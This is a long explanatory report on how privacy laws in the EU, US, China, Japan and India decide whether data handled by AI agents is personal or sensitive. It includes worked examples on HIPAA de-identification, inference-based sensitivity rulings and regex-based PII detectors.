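For the company, all 8,000 rows are personal data because it can look up any code. When it collected the complaints, it should have told customers who would receive them. Under the SRB judgment, the fact that the recipient saw only codes doesn't excuse a gap in the company's privacy notice.

The company sends the file to a contractor, which sorts the complaints by subject and never receives the key. The file isn't anonymous for the contractor just because it lacks the key, since the CJEU's conditions also cover identifying people by cross-checking with other information. The glove complaint identifies nobody, but the pumpkin complaint probably does, because such contests tend to publish their results and anyone could find last October's runner-up online in a minute or two. If the contractor's staff work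 on a closed system, under a contract that forbids them to look people up, the contractor has a reasonable case that the file is anonymous in its hands. The case is weaker with the contract alone, because the CJEU's exception is for identification that is "prohibited by law", and it is debatable whether a promise between two companies counts as a legal prohibition.

Suppose a market-research firm gets the same file and asks an agent that can search the web to sort it. The firm is the holder, and the agent's tools are among the means available to the firm.

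There is a respectable argument that an agent's ability to search the web doesn't change whether information identifies a person. People have had search engines for decades, and the pumpkin grower was already identifiable to anyone who used one. The CJEU took online information into account well before agents were common. In *OC v Commission* (2024), an EU body had published a press release about a woman without naming her, and the Court considered whether readers could identify her by combining its details with information online. The firm can add that it asked the agent to sort complaints, not to find customers, and that Recital 26 is about means someone is likely to use.

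The argument holds for the pumpkin grower but not for the beekeeper. To identify her, someone would have to find the library in Mol, work out which Tuesday she meant and read through old event listings. If this takes a person 20 minutes at €30 an hour, one row costs €10, and the whole file costs €80,000 and takes more than 2,600 hours. A court could well call that disproportionate for a file of complaints about gloves and beehives. If an agent can do the same search for 5 cents a row, the file costs €400. These prices are invented, but Recital 26 names cost and time as factors, and an agent lowers both, so rows that were safe because a search took too much effort lose that protection.

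The firm's innocent purpose does not help it much either. An agent that doesn't know what a weigh-off is may search for the phrase together with the town, just to classify the complaint, and find the grower's name in the results. His name is then in the agent's working text and probably in its logs, even though nobody set out to identify him.

The search also discloses data, because the agent sends the customer's words to a search company that may hold other information linking them to him. If the firm cannot rule that out, the search is a transfer of personal data under the SRB judgment, even if the firm could not have identified the man on its own. The Commission's proposed wording on subsequent recipients might have let the firm treat the query as anonymous.

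Search tools therefore change the answer for some of the third holder's rows. No search will reveal who bought the gloves. But the firm can't tell which rows are safe without examining all of them, so it should treat the whole file as personal data while the agent can search the web.

The firm can strengthen its claim that it cannot identify the people complaining by changing the system. Sorting complaints about late fertiliser doesn't require the internet, so the firm can run that task without the search tool, leave out the town and delete the complaint text once the agent has assigned a subject. It should also keep a record of which tools the agent had. According to ICLE, the Advocate General in the SRB case wanted a controller that claims it cannot identify people to prove it with facts. It is easier to prove that an agent had no search tool than that it obeyed an instruction not to look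 anyone up. Some risk remains because a model may recognise a well-known person from its training data, and experiments on re-identification by language models offer some evidence of how large that risk is.

If the firm turns the search tool back on a year later for another task while the old file is still in the agent's memory, the firm has to reassess whether the file is personal data, even though the file hasn't changed.

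## How United States law makes the answer depend on who holds the data

In the EU, the same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, because only one of them can identify the people in it. Under US federal law, the answer depends mostly on what kind of organisation the holder is. Congress wrote separate privacy statutes for health care, finance, schools and children's websites, with little in between. One exception is a Justice Department rule on sending bulk data about Americans to countries such as China. An agent that reads "Potassium 5.9, call her today" can tell that this is health information but not whether federal health privacy law applies, because the same sentence could appear in a hospital's files or in a text message between two sisters.

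### Four federal statutes and the holders they bind

Federal health privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, bind "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data into standard formats, and health care providers that send health information electronically for transactions such as insurance claims. A therapist who takes only cash and never files a claim can fall outside these rules. Under *Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a company that handles patients' information on a covered entity's behalf is a "business associate", and so are its subcontractors. A company that hosts the model behind a hospital's agent will normally be a business associate.

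These organisations must safeguard "protected health information", which relates to someone's health, care or payment for care and either identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. According to HHS, the federal health department, names and telephone numbers in a phone book are not protected, but the same names are protected in a list of people treated at a certain clinic. Employment records that a hospital keeps as an employer are exempt. If a nurse breaks her arm and is treated at her own hospital, HIPAA covers her X-ray but not the sick note in her personnel file.

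The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) binds financial institutions, a term that includes mortgage brokers, payday lenders and tax preparers as well as banks. It protects "nonpublic personal information", meaning identifiable information that a consumer gives the institution to get a financial product or service, or that the institution obtains while providing one. The information need not be financial, since even the fact that someone is a customer can count. The Act covers only products obtained for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not cover a florist's business account. When a bank passes protected information to an unaffiliated company, the Act limits how that company may reuse it. These rules may change, since Congress was considering a major rewrite of federal financial privacy law in August, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy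 Law, But There's a Catch* (2026).

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools and universities that receive money from the federal education department. It protects "education records", which relate directly to a student and are maintained by the school or someone acting for it. Its regulations, like the GDPR, include an open-ended test of identifiability, but FERPA's test is always whether a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, could identify the student. A tutor whom parents hire directly may hold the same marks as the school without FERPA applying. HIPAA's definition of protected health information excludes education records, so a list of pupils' allergies in a state school's office usually falls under FERPA.

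The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to commercial websites and online services that are aimed at children under 13, or that actually know they are collecting personal data from one. They generally need a parent's verifiable consent first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, defines personal information to include names, contact details, precise location, recordings of a child's voice and persistent identifiers that recognise a device over time. In 2025 it added government-issued identifiers, such as passport numbers, and biometric ones, such as voiceprints and facial templates. It also barred operators from keeping children's data indefinitely, and most of the changes became binding in April 2026. COPPA covers what a service collects online from the child, so it applies if a nine-year-old tells a homework agent her name and address, but not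 if her father types them into a shopping agent to order her a bicycle.

### Removing HIPAA's 18 identifiers

HIPAA's privacy rule offers two ways to turn patients' records into "de-identified" data, which the rule no longer restricts. Under the simpler one, Safe Harbor, the holder first removes 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* lists the 18 kinds, and the table groups them.

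| Group | Identifiers to remove |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Names; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Places | Anything smaller than a state, except some three-digit postcode prefixes |
| Dates and ages | All parts of dates about the person except the year; ages over 89 |
| Numbers that institutions issue | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
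| Vehicles and devices | Vehicle identifiers, including number plates; device identifiers |
| Online | Web addresses; IP addresses |
| Body | Biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs and similar images |
| Everything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

The holder may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code, the five-digit American postcode, if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them, and must otherwise replace them with 000. In the 2000 census, 17 of these three-digit areas had 20,000 people or fewer, but HHS tells holders to use the latest figures. Ages over 89 go into a single group, "90 or older", and the holder must remove or generalise any year that would reveal such an age.

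Parts of identifiers count as well, so a patient's initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number must be removed. The holder may give each record a code for its own later use if the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the holder keeps the method of reversing it secret. An unkeyed hash of the medical record number, which is a scrambled version that anyone can compute, doesn't qualify. A recipient could hash every possible record number and look for a match.

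The second step is to check whether the holder has "actual knowledge" that someone could still identify the patient from what remains. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital has it if the record describes the patient as a former president of the state university, or if newspapers reported that she gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once. Having read studies about re-identification does not by itself count as actual knowledge.

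### One discharge note

Suppose a hospital's agent has to de-identify this note:

"Walter Pruitt, 93, of Ely, Nevada 89301. Record 550218. Admitted 4 March 2026 with a broken hip after slipping on ice. Retired piano tuner, lives with daughter June (775-555-0142). Seen by Dr Tarrant."

| In the note | What Safe Harbor requires | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Walter Pruitt | Remove the name | "Patient" |
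| 93 | Group ages over 89 | "90 or older" |
| Ely, Nevada 89301 | Remove the town; 893 is one of the 17 prefixes | "Nevada, 000" |
| Record 550218 | Remove | Nothing |
| 4 March 2026 | Keep only the year | "2026" |
| June and her number | Remove a relative's identifiers too | "Lives with daughter" |
| Broken hip, ice | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Retired piano tuner | Nothing, unless it is unique or known to identify him | Unchanged |
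| Dr Tarrant | Nothing | Unchanged |

The doctor's name can stay because the list covers people connected with the patient, and HHS confirms that it doesn't cover care providers. Nevada probably has several retired piano tuners, so the hospital has no obvious reason to treat Walter's occupation as unique. If a nurse on the project knows him, the answer may change.

This note would probably still count as personal data under the GDPR's test. A reader could look up Dr Tarrant, find that she works in Ely, and search for a piano tuner in his nineties in a town of a few thousand people. A single newspaper profile would be enough to identify him, and an agent with a search tool could find it in seconds. Dr Tarrant's name is also personal data about her, which HIPAA doesn't protect because she isn't the patient. If a research company in Copenhagen receives a file of such notes, "de-identified under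 HIPAA" describes what the American hospital did, but the company still has to apply the GDPR's test.

Safe Harbor's advantage is that a hospital can check most of it mechanically, but applying the list to free text requires judgement. HHS requires a hospital to remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, if it is recognisable as one. It allows the hospital to keep "Newark, NJ" in an intake note when nobody can tell whether it is the patient's address or the place where his car was hit. HHS also gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio.

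### Expert determination

The other route relies on a qualified expert's judgement instead of a list. The expert must find only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. In the typical process HHS describes, the expert estimates how easily the recipients could identify people, recommends and applies changes to the data, and measures the risk again, repeating until it is low enough.

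To estimate the risk, the expert considers whether each detail stays the same over time, whether it also appears in a source that names people, and how few people share it. A blood glucose reading may be unusual, but it changes and rarely appears in public, whereas a birth date never changes and appears in many public registers. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, which is about 136,000 people in a population of 340 million. With full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code, the estimated share rises to more than half.

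The expert can then delete details, make them less precise or alter them slightly. In Walter's note, the expert might remove the doctor's name and change "piano tuner" to "skilled trade". The expert can also keep details that Safe Harbor requires deleting, such as exact dates, if the overall risk remains very small.

This route is closer to the GDPR because it depends on what the recipient can find out. HHS sets no numerical limit for a "very small" risk and requires no particular qualification, so the result depends heavily on the expert. The price of other data also affects the risk. In HHS's example, voter registers were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same data could be riskier to share in North Carolina. An expert who assumed that a person would do the searching should reconsider when the recipient starts using agents. Some experts already put an expiry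 date on their findings for reasons like this, though the rule doesn't require one.

### What the states add

California's privacy law, the CCPA, has a definition of personal data that doesn't depend on the sector. It covers information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular person or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one, directly or indirectly. Because the definition includes households, a thermostat's log from a shared flat can be personal data even if nobody knows which flatmate changed the temperature. An amendment in force since 2025 makes clear that personal data can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it.

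The CCPA excludes publicly available information, such as lawfully released government records and what people have made public about themselves. It therefore doesn't cover a builder's name and licence number in a state register, though the GDPR would protect them. An agent working under both laws has to record where it found each item, since the text alone won't show whether it came from a public register or a private email.

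Most other states use a similar test of reasonable linkability, but for individuals only, and they also exclude public information. The larger differences concern who must comply. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) compares the four laws enacted this year, in Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont. All four exclude data about people as employees or business contacts, which California covers. They also exempt organisations regulated by HIPAA or GLBA, and the data those statutes cover. In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, Solove (2026) finds that every state law of this kind exempts data under HIPAA, FERPA and GLBA, so the agent's operator has to check first whether one of these federal statutes covers the data.

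A shop might have 600 employees and 30,000 customers in each of four states, sell no data and hold nothing sensitive. Once the new rules are in force, Alabama's and Delaware's laws will cover it, but Oklahoma's and Vermont's will not. Alabama's threshold is 25,000 consumers, Oklahoma's is 100,000 and Vermont's is 35,000. Delaware's will fall to 10,000 under amendments that take effect in January 2027, according to Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026). If the shop's agent then starts noting customers' allergies, Vermont's rules on consumer health data will probably apply from the first customer, because they cover anyone who does business in the state. The rest of Vermont's law will apply if the shop handled sensitive data about at least 3,000 Vermonters in the previous calendar year (each state has its own list of what is sensitive). Delaware will also regulate some companies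 that receive data from a covered business, however few customers they have, and these could include the provider of a tool that the agent calls.

Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws in November 2026, while the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) counted 24 in June. The counts probably differ because some omit Florida, whose law is limited to companies with revenue above $1 billion (Codamail, *US State Privacy Laws*). Massachusetts may be the next state to enact such a law. Its House passed a bill 146 to 0 in June (WBUR, *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026), but the state had not enacted it by mid-October.

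Congress has not passed a general privacy law, and experts interviewed for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) did not expect it to pass one this year. The Republican-backed SECURE Data Act would replace state privacy laws with one national standard, but critics object that it would weaken protections in states such as California, according to IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026).

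### One blood test, three holders

Nora lives in Seattle and takes a blood test that measures her average blood sugar. Her result, 6.1%, is in the prediabetes range, and three agents handle it.

The first belongs to the hospital. The result is protected health information, and the company that hosts the agent's model needs a business associate contract. The agent may send the result to another doctor for Nora's treatment. For most other purposes, such as billing, it must limit what it sends to the minimum necessary, and it can't attach her entire medical record unless the hospital can specifically justify that.

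Nora then uploads the result to a fitness company, whose agent plans her meals. The company isn't a covered entity, so HIPAA doesn't apply. It would apply if the hospital had hired the company to provide a health record app to its patients, because the company would then be a business associate. The app and the number on its screen could be identical in both cases, but whether HIPAA applies would depend on a contract that the agent has probably never seen.

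Without that contract, the company still has to follow Washington's My Health My Data Act, which requires Nora's consent to collect or share her health data beyond what the meal plan requires. JD Supra's *Data Privacy in 2026* notes that counts of comprehensive state laws leave this act out because it covers only one sector. The FTC can also act against deceptive privacy promises, and its breach rule requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. If Nora lived in Alabama and the company had 200 employees and sold no data, the state's new privacy law would exempt the company, and mainly the FTC's rules would apply.

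Finally, Nora asks her own assistant what 6.1% means. HIPAA doesn't restrict what patients do with their own copies. If the model runs entirely on her phone, no company holds the result. If a company hosts the model, its position is much like the fitness company's. If the assistant forwards the result to a new doctor who bills insurers electronically, the doctor's copy is protected health information, although Nora's still isn't.

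For each record, the operator therefore has to note which organisation holds it, what kind of organisation that is, and whom it is acting for, as well as which laws might apply.

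## Deciding whether personal data is sensitive

Once an operator has found that a record is personal data under a given law, it still has to check whether that law also treats the record as sensitive, because the rules for sensitive data can forbid what the ordinary rules allow. Lucía's employer in Madrid may be able to rely on its legitimate interests to keep a log of her hotel bookings, but not to record her knee operation. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of the article's exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law. The exceptions do not include legitimate interests, and they include necessity for a contract only for certain contracts with health professionals.

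### The EU's list

Article 9 of the GDPR covers data that reveals someone's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to uniquely identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The GDPR's recitals justify the list by the risks to people's fundamental rights and freedoms, which helps explain why it includes union membership but not bank details. Employers and governments have often punished people for joining a union, whereas a stolen account number usually costs its owner money.

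Some entries, such as biometric data, are narrower than they look. Under GDPR recital 51, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a photograph is biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. The photo on a staff badge is therefore not biometric data by itself, but a face template, the set of numbers a recognition program computes from the photo, is biometric data if the program uses it to identify the employee.

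### Traits that someone can infer

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in a Lithuanian case held that Article 9 covers data from which a listed trait can be deduced, as well as data that states one outright. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online with the names of spouses and partners. Names are not on Article 9's list, but anyone who reads a man's declaration and finds a male partner named in it can deduce the sexual orientation of both.

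Article 9 refers to data "revealing" beliefs or ethnic origin but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Court accepted that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. It still treated the two groups the same way, because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal" and a narrow reading would have weakened the protection that Article 9 is meant to give.

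The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) went further. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because nobody had asked customers to consent to the use of their health data. The customers had entered only a name, a delivery address and the details of the product. According to Fratini (2024), Advocate General Szpunar advised that this was not health data if it supported only "hypothetical or imprecise conclusions" about the buyer. People may buy cough syrup for their children, for example, or painkillers to keep at home for later.

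The Court disagreed. Data about an order is health data if it can reveal something about a person's health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction", and it is enough that the medicine is probably for the customer. If the medicine is for someone else, the order may be health data about that person, for example when the parcel goes to their home. As in a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court said it doesn't matter whether the inference is correct or whether the company wanted to draw it. So when a user tells a shopping agent to send haemorrhoid cream to his brother's flat, the agent is handling health data about the brother, even if the user is sending it as a joke.

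In July 2026, the CJEU limited what counts as health data. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026) concerned four athletes banned for doping who objected to Austrian rules that put their names and bans online. The Court held that a ban does not in principle reveal anything about an athlete's health, and that naming the banned substance generally doesn't either. The substance's name can become health data when other information about the athlete gives it a medical meaning. The Court's example is an athlete who takes the substance because of a specific illness but never applied for a medical exemption.

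The two rulings are consistent if sensitivity depends on what the data suggests about the particular person. Someone who orders medicine from a pharmacy probably wants to treat a health problem, while a sprinter with a steroid in her blood probably took it to run faster rather than to treat an illness.

### Criminal records and national ID numbers

Article 10 has separate rules for criminal records, so they are not on Article 9's list. An organisation may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides appropriate safeguards. National legislation can itself violate Article 10. In April 2026 the CJEU ruled that legal amendments in Hungary did so, as Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 153* (2026) reports.

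The CJEU decides for itself which offences are criminal, whatever a country calls them. In 2021 it held that penalty points for traffic offences fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which covers data about criminal offences. Those points came from a rule that applied to everyone. In the doping case it held that Article 10 did not apply, because anti-doping rules bind only athletes and work like professional discipline. An agent that screens job applicants in the EU could therefore record a candidate's four-year doping ban from cycling under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but would need specific legal authority to record the points on his driving licence.

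Article 87 of the GDPR lets each member state set its own conditions for processing national identification numbers, subject to appropriate safeguards. Denmark, for instance, allows companies to process its civil registration number only on certain grounds, such as consent or a legal requirement. To know how its agent may use such a number, an operator has to check the law of the country that issued it as well as the GDPR.

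### China's test of harm

Article 28 of the PIPL defines sensitive data by the harm that a leak or misuse is likely to cause. Its examples, in DigiChina's translation (Creemers and Webster, 2021), are biometric characteristics, religious beliefs, "specially-designated status", medical health, financial accounts and location tracking. The article also covers all personal data about children under 14, even a name on a list of chess club members. To handle children's data, an organization needs the consent of a parent or guardian and must set special rules for it. The ordinary rules apply to the name once the child turns 14, so an agent that follows the PIPL may have to learn a user's age to know how to treat their other data.

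The recommended national standard *GB/T 45574-2025*, in force since 1 November 2025, gives practical rules for applying this test. Its drafters included Ant, Douyin, Alibaba, Huawei and Peking University Cancer Hospital, which all handle a lot of the data it covers. SESEC's *Standard for Security Requirements on Processing of Sensitive Personal Information* lists the standard's eight categories, which are those in Article 28 plus a final one for any other data whose leak could cause the same harms.

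The harm test can override the standard's examples in both directions. As DLA Piper explains, an item on the list may not be sensitive if its exposure would not cause the harms in Article 28, while ordinary items can become sensitive when someone combines them. For example, one delivery address is ordinary data, but the dates and times of fifty deliveries might show when a flat is usually empty, which a burglar could use.

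The standard also excludes approximate location worked out from an IP address. An agent can therefore use an IP address to guess that a user is in Chengdu and show the weather there without taking on the duties that apply to sensitive data. Those duties do apply to a continuous record of the user's movements through the city, which SESEC lists as one of the eight categories of sensitive data.

An earlier Chinese specification had a broader list of sensitive data, which in DigiChina's translation includes identity card numbers, the contents of communications, accommodation information and transaction data. DLA Piper reports that the new standard's examples are generally narrower, but SESEC's summary of them still includes transaction records. An operator can avoid depending on summaries by applying the harm test to the records it holds. It should write down its reasons in case it has to prove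 that it was not at fault.

The classification matters especially for agents that browse the web. According to DLA Piper, the standard recommends against using automatic tools, such as scripts, to collect sensitive data from websites and apps. It also recommends storing such data separately and de-identifying it by default when showing it on a screen. An agent that copies whole web pages into its memory would have trouble following any of these recommendations.

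### California, Colorado and Washington

The list of sensitive data in California's CCPA overlaps with the EU's but was clearly also written with identity theft in mind. It includes Social Security, passport and driving licence numbers, and account numbers together with the password or code that gives access to them. It also includes citizenship and immigration status, union membership, and location within a radius of 1,850 feet. Since January 2026, regulations have added data about people the business knows are under 16.

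Under one entry that matters a great deal for agents, the contents of someone's mail, email and text messages are sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient. If a company runs an assistant that reads its users' inboxes, every message the assistant opens may be sensitive data, even a trivial one.

Classifying data as sensitive has milder consequences in California than in Europe. Californians can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive data to certain purposes, but the business does not generally need consent first. The right to limit does not apply if the business collects or uses the data for purposes other than inferring characteristics about the person. In the EU, the company's purpose is irrelevant, as the pharmacy case shows.

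Colorado requires consent for sensitive data, and its regulations treat ordinary data as sensitive when a company uses it to indicate a listed trait. In the regulations' example, a company uses location data showing a visit to a mosque to infer the visitor's religion. A company may draw some inferences about people over 13 without consent if the purpose is obvious, it deletes the inference within 24 hours, and it doesn't share the data, even with a processor. An agent whose model runs on another company's servers would probably fail the last condition.

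California and Colorado both protect neural data, which comes from measuring the activity of someone's nervous system, but their laws would often classify data from the same device differently. Readings from a headband that measures brain signals to help its wearer concentrate are sensitive data in California, but in Colorado they are sensitive only if the company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify people.

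Washington's My Health My Data Act covers one category, consumer health data, and defines it very broadly. The definition includes precise location data that could show someone tried to get health services, and health information a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. The state's attorney general has advised that buying toilet paper or deodorant does not ordinarily count, although both relate to bodily functions. But if a shop uses such purchases to calculate how likely a customer is to be pregnant, the score is consumer health data.

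### Japan and India

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information has a short list of sensitive data, meant to prevent discrimination and prejudice: race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime. A cabinet order adds items such as disabilities, medical examination results and arrests. Companies generally need consent to acquire this data.

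Japan's regulator takes nearly the opposite view to the CJEU on inference. Its guidelines exclude from sensitive data any information that only lets someone guess at a listed trait, such as the purchase or loan of religious books. They also treat nationality as a legal status, not as race.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act has no separate class of sensitive data. An HIV test result and a shoe size come under the same basic duties. The Act does have extra rules for the data of anyone under 18, and the government can consider sensitivity when it decides which organisations should have heavier duties. Until the Act's main duties begin in May 2027, companies remain subject to rules from 2011 that do have a sensitive class, which includes passwords, bank and card details, health, sexual orientation and biometrics. An operator that deletes its sensitive category for India before then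 would be acting too early.

### Ten items under five laws

In the table, "yes" means that the law puts the item under its stricter rules for sensitive data.

| Item | EU | China | California | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account number | No | Yes | Only with a password or access code | No | Yes, until May 2027 |
| Precise location | Not by itself | Yes, if it tracks movements | Yes | No | No |
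| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Union membership | Yes | Depends on harm | Yes | No | No |
| National ID number | No, but Article 87 allows national conditions | Depends on harm | Yes | No, but a separate statute applies | No, but a separate statute applies |
| A 13-year-old's name | No | Yes | Yes, if the business knows the age | No | No, but rules for under-18s start in May 2027 |
| Criminal record | Separate rules in Article 10 | Probably, because of the harm | No | Yes | No |
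| Face template | Yes, if used to identify someone | Yes | Yes, if used to identify someone | No | Yes, until May 2027 |
| Immigration status | No, unless it reveals ethnic origin | Depends on harm | Yes | No | No |
| Halal meal request | Probably, by inference | Probably, as a sign of religion | Right to limit applies only if used to infer traits | No | No |

No row has the same answer in all five columns. Religion comes closest, but it has no special status in India. Several answers also depend on facts beyond the data itself, such as what a company does with a face template or whether it knows a child's age.

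### Why an agent can't decide field by field

Idris is speaking at a conference in Rotterdam, and the organiser's agent handles his arrangements. In March he asks for halal lunches, and the agent saves this in its memory under "catering". In June he asks not to speak early on Friday afternoon, and the agent saves that under "availability". Plenty of non-Muslims eat halal food or would like Friday afternoon off, but someone who sees both notes beside his name will probably conclude that he is a Muslim who attends Friday prayers.

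Neither field is called "religion", so a program that classifies fields by their labels would miss this. It would also miss that the March note supported a stronger inference once the agent wrote the June note, even though nobody had edited the March note. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the record would count as sensitive even if Idris's only reasons were liking the food and having a train to catch.

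Listing dangerous combinations in advance is not practical either. A person could review the 190 possible pairs of fields in a 20-field form, but there are also 1,140 possible groups of three. Free text has no fixed fields, so its combinations can't be listed this way. The agent therefore has to consider together everything it is about to store or send, what it already holds about the person, and what the recipient is likely to know. The caterer needs to know that one guest eats halal food. If the agent sends the order without a name and the caterer can't otherwise tell whose meal it is, the order reveals nothing about Idris.

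### Whether inference makes everything sensitive

Almost any record supports some inference about a listed trait. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, a street can suggest religion, and a weekly grocery order can suggest diabetes. According to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, the rulings mean that "the mere possibility of inferring" a protected trait brings data under Article 9's prohibition. If that is right, a company would need explicit consent or another exception to process nearly any personal data, and the sensitive category would no longer distinguish the data that most needs protection.

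The European Commission apparently found this somewhat persuasive. A draft of its Digital Omnibus would have changed how the GDPR treats sensitive data, but the Commission dropped the change before publishing the package in November 2025. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved".

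The case for counting inferences is that people suffer the same harm whether sensitive information is inferred or stated. A man whose employer infers from his partner's name that he is gay is no better off than one whose employer reads it on a form. A rule limited to explicit statements would be easy to avoid, since a company could delete its "religion" column and keep meal orders that suggest a person's religion. The doping judgment also shows that the CJEU does not accept every conceivable inference. If a substance found in an athlete's blood is generally not health data, a record of someone buying sugar is unlikely to be.

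This answers the objection for meal orders and medicines, where the link to the person is fairly specific. It is less convincing for surnames, because the Court has not explained how strong an inference has to be. Colorado and Washington avoid much of the problem by treating the data as sensitive only once a company draws the inference or uses the data to draw it. That test works well for a shop with a database but is harder to apply to a language model. An agent that reads Idris's two requests and moves his talk away from prayer time has arguably used his religion, even though nobody asked it to infer anything and its output never mentions religion.

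An operator in the EU can reasonably treat data as sensitive when it points to a particular person's trait listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, as a medicine order does. It can also reasonably treat a surname as ordinary data as long as the agent doesn't use what the name might suggest. The operator should also forbid the agent from recording guesses about these traits. A memory note that reads "probably Muslim" is sensitive data under Article 9 even if the guess is wrong, and it will still be there the next time the agent looks the person up.

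## Why pattern-matching detectors fail in other countries

Before an agent can apply any of these rules to a message, software called a detector has to mark the personal data in the message. The simplest detectors use regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns of characters that a program searches for. For example, the regex `\d{3}-\d{4}` finds any three digits followed by a hyphen and four more digits, such as 555-0142. Developers tend to write these patterns for the documents they know, so a pattern that works on British or American documents may find very little in Chinese ones.

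### From a pattern to a score

Presidio, a detector from Microsoft, is a useful example because its code is open source. It looks for "PII", or personally identifiable information, a common American term for personal data. Presidio has a separate component, called a recogniser, for each type of data. Most recognisers use regexes, while a small language-processing model looks for names and places.

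One recogniser finds NHS numbers, which identify patients in England, Wales and the Isle of Man. *stdnum.gb.nhs*, the documentation of a Python library for checking these numbers, gives 943 476 5870 as a valid example. The recogniser first looks for ten digits. Many other numbers have ten digits, including American phone numbers, so a match on the pattern alone gets a middling score. The score was 0.5 out of 1 in a 2022 bug report reproduced in Lightrun's *mismatched scores returned from analyzerengine*.

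The recogniser then tests the check digit, a final digit calculated from all the others to catch typing errors. The check digit of an NHS number is found by multiplying the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, adding the results, dividing the total by 11 and subtracting the remainder from 11. An answer of 11 counts as 0, and an answer of 10 makes the number invalid because no single digit can represent it. Here the total is 90 + 36 + 24 + 28 + 42 + 30 + 20 + 24 + 14 = 308, which is exactly 28 × 11, so the remainder is 0 and the check digit should be 0. The last digit is 0, so the number passes and Presidio raises its score to 1.0.

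Nearby keywords can also raise a score. A sample configuration in Microsoft's *Customizing recognizer registry from file* gives the pattern for an American ZIP code a score of only 0.01, because almost any five digits match it. The configuration lists "zip" and "code" as supporting words for English text and "código" and "postal" for Spanish. Presidio then discards every match that scores below a threshold. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, the default threshold is zero, so an operator who never sets one gets even the weakest matches.

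Detectors differ in how they use check digits and keywords. In Presidio, an NHS number that passes the check-digit test gets the maximum score, so keywords can't affect it. Microsoft's commercial rule, described in *U.K. national health service number*, requires further evidence for high confidence, such as a keyword within 300 characters. PDF Tools' *pattern recognizers* describes a detector that can be set either to discard numbers that fail the check or to lower their score by 0.30.

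### Real numbers that a pattern misses

A Chinese identity card number has 18 characters, made up of 17 digits and a check character that can be any digit or X, which stands for ten. A detector that matches only 18 digits in a row (`\d{18}`) therefore misses numbers such as 11010519491231002X. The eleven possible check characters are about equally likely, so the detector misses about one number in eleven, which in China means well over 100 million people. The pattern `\d{17}[\dX]` accepts either a digit or an X at the end.

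The corrected pattern can still fail because of the text around the number. Developers often put `\b` at both ends of a pattern so that it won't match part of a longer number. `\b` matches a word boundary, the point where a letter or digit meets something else, such as a space. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and Python, the language Presidio is written in, treats Chinese characters as letters. So 身份证号11010519491231002X ("identity card number" followed by the number itself) has no boundary before the first digit, and the pattern `\b\d{17}[\dX]\b` misses the number unless someone types a space before it. A safer pattern only requires that no other digit touches the number. Presidio's *Changelog* records that in February 2026 developers added conditions on the neighbouring characters to the pattern for South Korean resident registration numbers.

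The pattern `[0-9]` misses digits written in other characters. An Arabic message may give the phone number 0501234567 as ٠٥٠١٢٣٤٥٦٧, and Japanese forms often contain wide digits such as ０９０. `\d` matches both kinds in Python but not in JavaScript, so a team that moves a detector from a Python server to JavaScript on its website can start missing these numbers without changing the pattern. A common clean-up step, NFKC normalisation, converts the wide Japanese digits to ordinary ones but leaves the Arabic ones unchanged.

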